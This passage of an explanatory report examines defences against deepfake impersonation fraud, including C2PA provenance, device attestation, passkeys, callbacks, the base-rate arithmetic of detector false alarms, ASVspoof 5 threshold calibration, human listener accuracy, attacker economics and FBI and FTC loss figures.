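Provenance systems let people check where a genuine file came from, rather than trying to detect fakes. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. When a camera or editing program using C2PA saves a file, it writes a short record of what it did, adds a digital fingerprint of the content and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody alters the content afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches.

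Camera makers and photo-editing software already use the standard, and the EU's marking duty has led AI companies to adopt it too. Claude attaches C2PA credentials to supported files such as PNG and JPEG images, and anyone can check them with a free tool. But Claude doesn't generate audio or video, as UN University's *Provenance, Not Proof* notes, so its credentials don't cover the media used to impersonate voices and faces.

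The record is stored beside the content, in the file's metadata, and is easily lost. Anthropic lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the ways this happens. The EU code asks signatories not to strip existing marks from files their systems process, according to the picture industry association CEPIC, but it doesn't bind a messaging app that hasn't signed.

A missing signature is weak evidence that a video is fake when few genuine videos are signed. Suppose that 10% of genuine videos arrive with a valid signature and no fakes do. The absence of a signature then multiplies the odds that a video is fake by 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1. If 99% of genuine videos were signed, it would multiply the odds by 100. The open internet is much closer to the first case. An insurer that accepts photos of damage only from its own app can get close to the second, because it can require genuine claimants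 to submit signed photos.

A valid signature shows only which device or program handled the file, so a camera that signs its pictures will also sign a picture of a deepfake on a screen. A signature is most useful to someone who wants to be believed, such as a company that signs every video its chief executive publishes.

### Checks on the device and the account

Device attestation uses the same kind of signature to protect a live check. A chip in the phone uses a key installed by the manufacturer to sign a statement that the phone is genuine and the app unmodified. The bank's server verifies this statement before accepting any video. An emulated phone or an altered app can't easily produce it, which makes injection attacks much harder, however good the face swap is. Someone can still play a deepfake on a screen and hold it up to a genuine phone, so the bank needs a detector for that. A laptop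 with an ordinary webcam may have no equivalent to attestation.

Defenders can also check whether a picture came from a particular camera. Each pixel in a camera's sensor responds to light slightly differently, which leaves a faint fixed pattern, known as photo response non-uniformity (PRNU), in every picture the camera takes. *Addressing Deepfake Issue in Selfie banking through camera based authentication* (2025) proposes that a bank store the pattern of the customer's camera. Face swaps made with a free tool passed a liveness check that looked for blinking and eye movement, but failed the comparison with the stored pattern. The test used only three cameras, and the researchers wrote the simple liveness check themselves. An attacker who has several original photos from the victim's phone could estimate its pattern and add it to the fake.

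Passkeys let a website verify a user without checking their face or voice. A passkey is a secret key stored on the user's device. When the user logs in, the website sends a random number, the user unlocks the device, and the device signs the number with the key. Even a perfect clone of the user's face or voice can't produce that signature, and a fake site can't collect a usable signature because each passkey works only with one website's address.

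Impersonation becomes useful to an attacker again when someone loses the phone that holds their passkey. The organisation has to let the customer or employee in some other way, often through a help desk, where a convincing voice can help an impostor. Archie Norman, the chairman of the British retailer Marks & Spencer, told MPs in 2025 that the cyberattack on the company had begun with a sophisticated impersonation. If one phone call is enough to reset an account, the passkey is only as strong as the help desk's judgement about that call. A second passkey registered in advance, a waiting period or a visit in person removes most of this weakness, but annoys people who really have lost a phone.

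Passkeys also don't help when the victim makes the payment. The Arup employee was authorised to use the company's systems, so the fraudsters only had to persuade him to pay.

### Checks between people

Calling back on a number the company already had would have exposed that fraud, and other documented cases support checks of this kind. In 2024 an attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive failed when the recipient asked a personal question that only the real executive could answer. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) also describes a 2026 case in Japan in which a suspected deepfake job applicant withdrew after the employer asked to meet in person.

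A check made after the payment mostly limits the damage. In 2019 fraudsters used a cloned voice to make an executive of a British energy company transfer €220,000, and a follow-up call then raised suspicion. Help Net Security's *Deepfake detection is losing ground to generative models* notes that automated detection played no part in the outcome of this case or those at Arup and Ferrari.

These few stories can't show how often the checks work. Companies seldom announce a fraud that a routine phone call stopped, and the press may also have missed cases where people followed the rules and still lost money. No published trial compares similar companies with and without a callback rule. The main argument for callbacks is that they don't depend on how good the fake is.

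An attacker can still get round a callback by tricking the phone company into handing over the executive's number, but callbacks probably fail most often because the employee never makes the call. Ho and colleagues illustrate this with an invented conversation in which a fake chief executive wants an urgent transfer for a secret acquisition. When the employee asks to check with the finance chief, the caller says there is no time and the deal will collapse. A callback rule works better under this pressure if it allows no exceptions for senior people and the payment system won't release the money until someone has recorded the callback.

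Requiring two people to approve a large payment also makes the fraudster's job harder, but here too, shared mistakes reduce the benefit. If a scam would fool each approver 20% of the time and they judge separately, it fools both only 4% of the time. If the second approver joins the same fake meeting, or signs because a trusted colleague already has, it could fool both close to 20% of the time. At Arup, a meeting full of fake colleagues helped make the request believable. The second approver should therefore confirm the request through a different channel.

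Families and small teams can agree on a code word. It costs nothing and needs no software, but people forget a word they never use, and a fraudster who tricks one member into revealing it can then use it on the others. Personal questions need no preparation, as the Ferrari case showed, but they are safe only if the answer isn't on social media or in a stolen mailbox.

### Judging the conversation

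Ho and colleagues at the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, propose that software should examine the interaction as well as the media. It would consider whether the caller has the authority they claim, which company records or a callback can confirm. It would also look for contradictions, requests outside normal procedure and attempts to avoid verification. Finally, it would look for pressure tactics such as urgency and appeals to authority, especially when several occur together and intensify.

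Unusual requests remain useful evidence of impersonation as generators improve, because an impersonator with a flawless voice still has to make them. This evidence would also work against a human impersonator who uses no AI, and it could trigger a warning during the conversation. Ho and colleagues would judge a defence by the share of attacks it stops before the victim acts and the share of legitimate conversations it leaves alone. They would compare it with having no defence, because some victims refuse anyway.

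Nobody has shown that labelling conversations for signs of fraud works. Ho and colleagues say they haven't tested whether annotators would agree on the labels, or whether the labels add anything to media detection. Real executives also make urgent, confidential requests, so the software could flag genuine ones. What sounds pushy differs between languages and workplaces. The software would also have to process private conversations, which many employees would dislike. A patient fraudster could avoid most of the signs by making a small, ordinary request, such as a change to a supplier's bank details, without any urgency. Only the check on authority would still catch that, and it needs only a phone call to the supplier.

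## How accurate a detector has to be

Callbacks and similar checks work even against a flawless fake, but few organisations can run one on every call. A detector can pick out which calls to check. How accurate it has to be depends largely on how rare fakes are, but test results don't show this because many test collections contain at least as many fakes as genuine clips.

### A million calls and a hundred fakes

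Suppose a bank gets a million calls and 100 of them are fake. A detector that misclassifies 1% of fake calls and 1% of genuine ones catches 99 of the fakes, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine callers, so about 99% of the people it flags are real customers.

| Error rate in both directions | Fakes caught | Genuine callers flagged | Share of flags that are fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
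| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Almost all of the difference between the rows comes from the false alarm rate. Cutting the miss rate from 1% to 0.1% catches at most one more fake. A detector that misses half of the fakes but flags only one genuine caller in 10,000 would produce 50 correct flags and 100 wrong ones, a much better ratio than the detector with 1% errors achieves.

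Even the best published detector, ARCAS, would mostly flag genuine callers at the bank. Selvarajan and colleagues report that it flagged 219 of 138,688 genuine clips, or 0.16%, on the ASVspoof 5 test. Four fifths of the clips were fake, so 99.96% of its flags were correct. At the same error rates, it would flag about 1,600 genuine callers at the bank along with the 100 fakes, and only 6% of its flags would be correct. On the social media clips of ML-ITW, it flagged 4% of genuine speech. At that rate, it would flag 40,000 genuine callers.

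A bank can improve the ratio by running the detector only where fakes are more common. If half of the 100 fakes are among 10,000 calls that ask for a large transfer to a new recipient, a detector with a 1% error rate would flag about 100 genuine callers and catch nearly all of the 50 fakes. About a third of its flags would be correct, but it would not check the calls containing the other 50 fakes.

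Very low false alarm rates are also hard to verify. If a detector raises no false alarms on n genuine clips, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Showing that a rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 genuine clips with no false alarms. The Podonos leaderboard has 2,262 genuine clips. Pangram raised no false alarms on the 495 human passages in Epoch AI's test of text detectors, so its true rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

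### What a flag sets off

The harm from 10,000 false alarms depends on how the bank treats flagged calls. If it blocks them all, it turns away 10,000 customers to stop 99 frauds. If it only adds a note to the account, which might delay a large payment by a day, most of those customers will never notice. Between the two, the bank can ask the caller to confirm through its app or offer to call back on the number on file.

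A second check like this can make quite a weak detector useful. For example, the detector might catch 90% of fakes and flag 5% of genuine callers, while the second check costs $1 in staff time and customer patience and stops 95% of the impostors it is used on.

| What the bank does | Callers checked or blocked | Frauds stopped | Cost per fraud stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everybody | 1,000,000 | 95 | $10,500 |
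| Checks only flagged callers | 50,085 | 85 or 86 | $590 |
| Blocks flagged callers | 50,085 | 90 | 555 genuine customers turned away |

If the average fraud costs $10,000, checking every caller loses money, but checking only flagged callers saves much more than it costs. The detector makes this possible by raising the share of fakes among the callers under review from one in 10,000 to about one in 560, even though nearly all of its flags are wrong.

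The detector matters less when the check is nearly free. At five cents a caller, the bank could check everybody for $50,000, about $47,500 more than checking only the flagged callers. The extra checks would stop nine or ten more frauds, at a cost of about $5,000 per fraud stopped, so the bank would do better to check everybody and ignore the detector.

### Putting a price on each mistake

Until 2021 the ASVspoof contests ranked standalone detectors by equal error rate, which treats the two kinds of mistake as equally important. For ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues used a detection cost instead. They set the cost of rejecting a genuine clip at 1 and the cost of accepting a fake at 10, and assumed that 5% of clips are fake. The average cost per clip is then:

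0.95 × 1 × false alarm rate + 0.05 × 10 × miss rate

Dividing by 0.5 puts the result on a convenient scale:

detection cost = 1.9 × false alarm rate + miss rate

Passing everything gives a weighted error of 1, and flagging everything gives 1.9. A detector is worth having only if its weighted error is below 1, which means its false alarm rate times the weight (here 1.9) must be less than its catch rate.

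The weight depends heavily on the assumptions. The table applies the same formula to ARCAS's error rates on ASVspoof 5, first with an attack rate of 5% and then with the bank's rate of one in 10,000.

| Attack rate | Cost of a missed fake, if a false alarm costs 1 | Weight on false alarms | Detection cost of ARCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 1.9 | 0.004 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.58 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 100 | 0.16 |
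| 0.01% | 1,000 | 10 | 0.02 |

In the second row, a bank would do better to switch the detector off than to use it at that threshold, even though the detector is nearly perfect by laboratory measures. In the last row, the same detector removes 98% of the cost. The results differ because of how much a missed fake costs compared with a false alarm, which the bank partly controls. Replacing a block with a quick confirmation in the app makes each false alarm much cheaper, which moves the bank down the table without changing the detector.

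### Best in hindsight, useless in advance

Wang and colleagues calculated each entry's cost twice, once at the threshold that gives the lowest cost on the test data and once at a threshold the organisers fixed beforehand from the stated costs and attack rate. The table gives both figures for some of the leading entries.

| Entry | Rules | Cost with the best threshold in hindsight | Cost at the preset threshold |
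|---|---|---|---|
| T45 | open | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| T36 | open | 0.094 | 1.000 |
| T27 | open | 0.094 | 0.138 |
| T32 | closed | 0.244 | 0.996 |
| T24 | closed | 0.298 | 0.298 |

T45, the system mentioned earlier that had the best separation but gave every clip the same verdict, was no more useful at the preset threshold than having no detector. The same was true of 15 of the 34 open entries. Many teams probably gave the preset threshold little thought, because the ranking used only the figure calculated with a threshold chosen in hindsight, and the organisers encouraged but didn't require scores that suited the preset one.

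The preset threshold assumes that a score is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the clip is as genuine speech than as a fake. High scores in this contest therefore mean genuine. With the contest's costs, the best rule is to reject a clip when its probability as a fake is more than 1.9 times its probability as genuine speech, which corresponds to a score below −ln(1.9), or −0.64. T45's scores ran from 0 to 1, so none fell below the threshold and the system accepted every fake.

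Wang and colleagues then converted each score y with the formula ln(y ÷ (1 − y)). A score of 0.9 becomes 2.2, still above the threshold, but a score of 0.2 becomes −1.4, so the system now rejects the clip. The cutoff is an original score of about 0.34. The conversion greatly reduced T45's costs across a wide range of thresholds.

That formula worked because T45's scores already behaved much like probabilities. T27's developers used a more general method, logistic regression, which learns from labelled examples how much to scale and shift the scores. T27's cost at the preset threshold was still nearly 50% higher than its best possible cost. ARCAS had a cost of 0.0064 at the preset threshold and 0.0036 at the best threshold chosen in hindsight.

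If a detector is well calibrated, meaning its scores can be read as these ratios, an operator can also adapt to a new attack rate without retraining it. With the contest's costs and one fake in 10,000, the bank should reject a clip only when it is about 1,000 times as probable if fake as if genuine, so the threshold moves from −0.64 to −6.9. But Biswas found that a new generator can make the scores miscalibrated.

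### People as detectors

Many organisations would send a flagged recording to a member of staff to check. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), the largest test of human listeners so far, reports 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people who played an online game. In each round, the player heard one clip and had to decide whether it was genuine. It was genuine half the time and otherwise came from one of 138 speech generators. Players were right 68.7% of the time, recognising 71.2% of the fakes and 64.1% of the genuine clips. An automated detector was 94.5% accurate on the same clips.

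Fakes from the generators that impersonators are most likely to use were among the hardest to recognise. Players caught 61.3% of fakes from commercial services and 65.9% from systems built like language models, compared with about 75% to 77% from older designs and some newer open ones. The 71.2% average is probably a little low, because the game played fakes from the most convincing generators more often. But people answering a call from their boss usually don't know to listen for fakes, as the players did, so they would probably catch fewer.

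In a 2021 round of the same game, with 472 players and 13 generators, people recognised 72.9% of the fakes and 72.7% of the genuine clips. Their success with fakes barely changed over the next five years, while they became much more likely to mistake real speech for fake. Müller and Choong attribute this to growing scepticism, but part of the change may come from the clips. The 2021 fakes came from the ASVspoof 2019 contest, whose genuine speech was recorded in a studio, while the 2026 game included genuine recordings from the internet and volunteers' homes.

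Practice helped slightly. Players' accuracy rose from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after more than 15, although they saw the right answer every time. It then stopped improving. Age and native language made little difference, and people who rated themselves as IT experts did about four percentage points better than other players.

People do no better with faces. Volunteers in the DF26 test caught only about half of the generated videos. Müller and Choong also cite an analysis of 56 studies of sound, pictures, video and text, in which people were right 55.5% of the time overall.

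At these rates, people would make a poor second check. If staff listened again to the 10,098 calls flagged by the detector with 1% errors, and were as accurate as the players, they would clear about 6,400 genuine callers and still suspect 3,600. They would also clear 28 of the 99 fakes. This assumes that people's mistakes are independent of the detector's, which may be too generous. In the 2026 game the two partly overlapped, as both found the systems built like language models hard, but the detector coped better with the commercial services. A check that doesn't depend on the sound, such as a callback, avoids the problem.

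### When an attack pays

A detector can also protect people by making attacks unprofitable. For the attacker, the expected return is:

return per attempt = chance of success × gain − cost per attempt

Suppose a fraudster phones people in a relative's cloned voice. Two percent of the people called pay $5,000 each, so an attempt brings in $100 on average. Each attempt costs $20, mostly for the fraudster's time finding a voice sample and holding the conversation. If a flagged call always fails, a detector on the phone line changes the result as follows.

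| Cost per attempt | No detector | Detector catches 90% | Detector catches 99% | Catch rate at which the fraudster breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | +$80 | −$10 | −$19 | 80% |
| $2 | +$98 | +$8 | −$1 | 98% |
| $0.10 | +$99.90 | +$9.90 | +$0.90 | 99.9% |

Catching 90% of fakes is enough to make the manual version unprofitable. If software then finds the voice samples and holds the conversations, the cost drops to $2 and the attack becomes profitable again. Each time the attacker's costs fall tenfold, the detector has to let through a tenth as many fakes to keep the attack unprofitable, and lowering the threshold to do that would flag more genuine callers.

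Automation also raises the number of attempts. With no detector, a fraudster who makes 100 manual calls a week finds two victims and takes in $8,000. With software making 10,000 calls a week at $2 each against the detector that catches 90%, the same fraudster finds 20 victims and takes in $80,000. That is ten times as many victims, even though the detector works as designed.

These numbers are invented, but costs seem to be moving in this direction. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes investment scammers who use AI to quickly generate thousands of conversations, each looking different to its target. The model leaves out the risk of arrest and the money launderers' cut, both of which lower the return.

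The defender can also reduce the gain from each successful fraud. A $500 limit on first payments to a new recipient would cut the fraudster's takings by 90%, as much as the detector does. With both in place, an attempt brings in $1 on average, so the $2 version loses money. Limits are harder to apply to a large company, where big transfers are routine. If a fraudster had a 1% chance of persuading an employee to send the $25.6 million that Arup lost, an attempt would still be worth about $2,560 even with a detector that caught 99% of fakes, enough to fund a lot of preparation. For targets like that, a detector alone is very unlikely to deter fraudsters.

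### What the fraud figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, where the US public reports online crime, counted 22,364 AI-related complaints for 2025. They involved losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion lost in all complaints. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints. People aged 60 or over reported 39% of the AI-related losses.

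| Type of crime | AI-related losses | All losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support scams | $19 million | $2.13 billion | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
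| Government impersonation | $7 million | $798 million | 0.9% |

Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, most resembles the Arup case. Losses from the confidence scams include more than $5 million lost to callers posing as a relative in distress, some of them using cloned voices.

The $893 million is a poor measure of AI impersonation because it includes scams that impersonated nobody and misses some that did use a fake. It covers AI-written scripts and invented profiles that imitate nobody in particular, and perhaps frauds that only advertised an AI product. Investment fraud makes up 71% of the total, and the FBI doesn't report how much of that involved a fake celebrity or executive. A complaint counts as AI-related only if it contains some sign of AI, so the figure misses victims who never realised that a voice was cloned. The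 FBI takes the gap between the $632 million and the $8.65 billion as a sign that many victims don't recognise AI's part in a scam. That is plausible, but the gap would also exist if most investment scams didn't use AI.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, counts impersonation scams whether or not they involve AI. Consumers reported losing $3.5 billion to them in 2025, almost three times as much as in 2020, according to Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025*. This total includes many scams by text message or by a caller using their own voice. Adding it to the FBI's total could count some losses twice, because the FTC also collects reports from other government agencies.

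Many victims never report fraud. Consumers reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses of all kinds to the FTC in 2025, and the agency has estimated that the true cost for 2024 could be as high as $195.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, puts the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, as reported in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The group's estimates for AI-enabled fraud and for all online crime are each about seven times the FBI's figures. The group therefore seems to correct for people who don't report, but not for people who report a scam without knowing that AI was involved.

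Loss figures also leave out failed attempts, so a bank can't use them to work out what share of its calls are fake. It would have to run a reliable check on a random sample of callers, including those the detector passed. If one call in 10,000 is fake, a sample of 10,000 calls has a 37% chance of containing no fakes.
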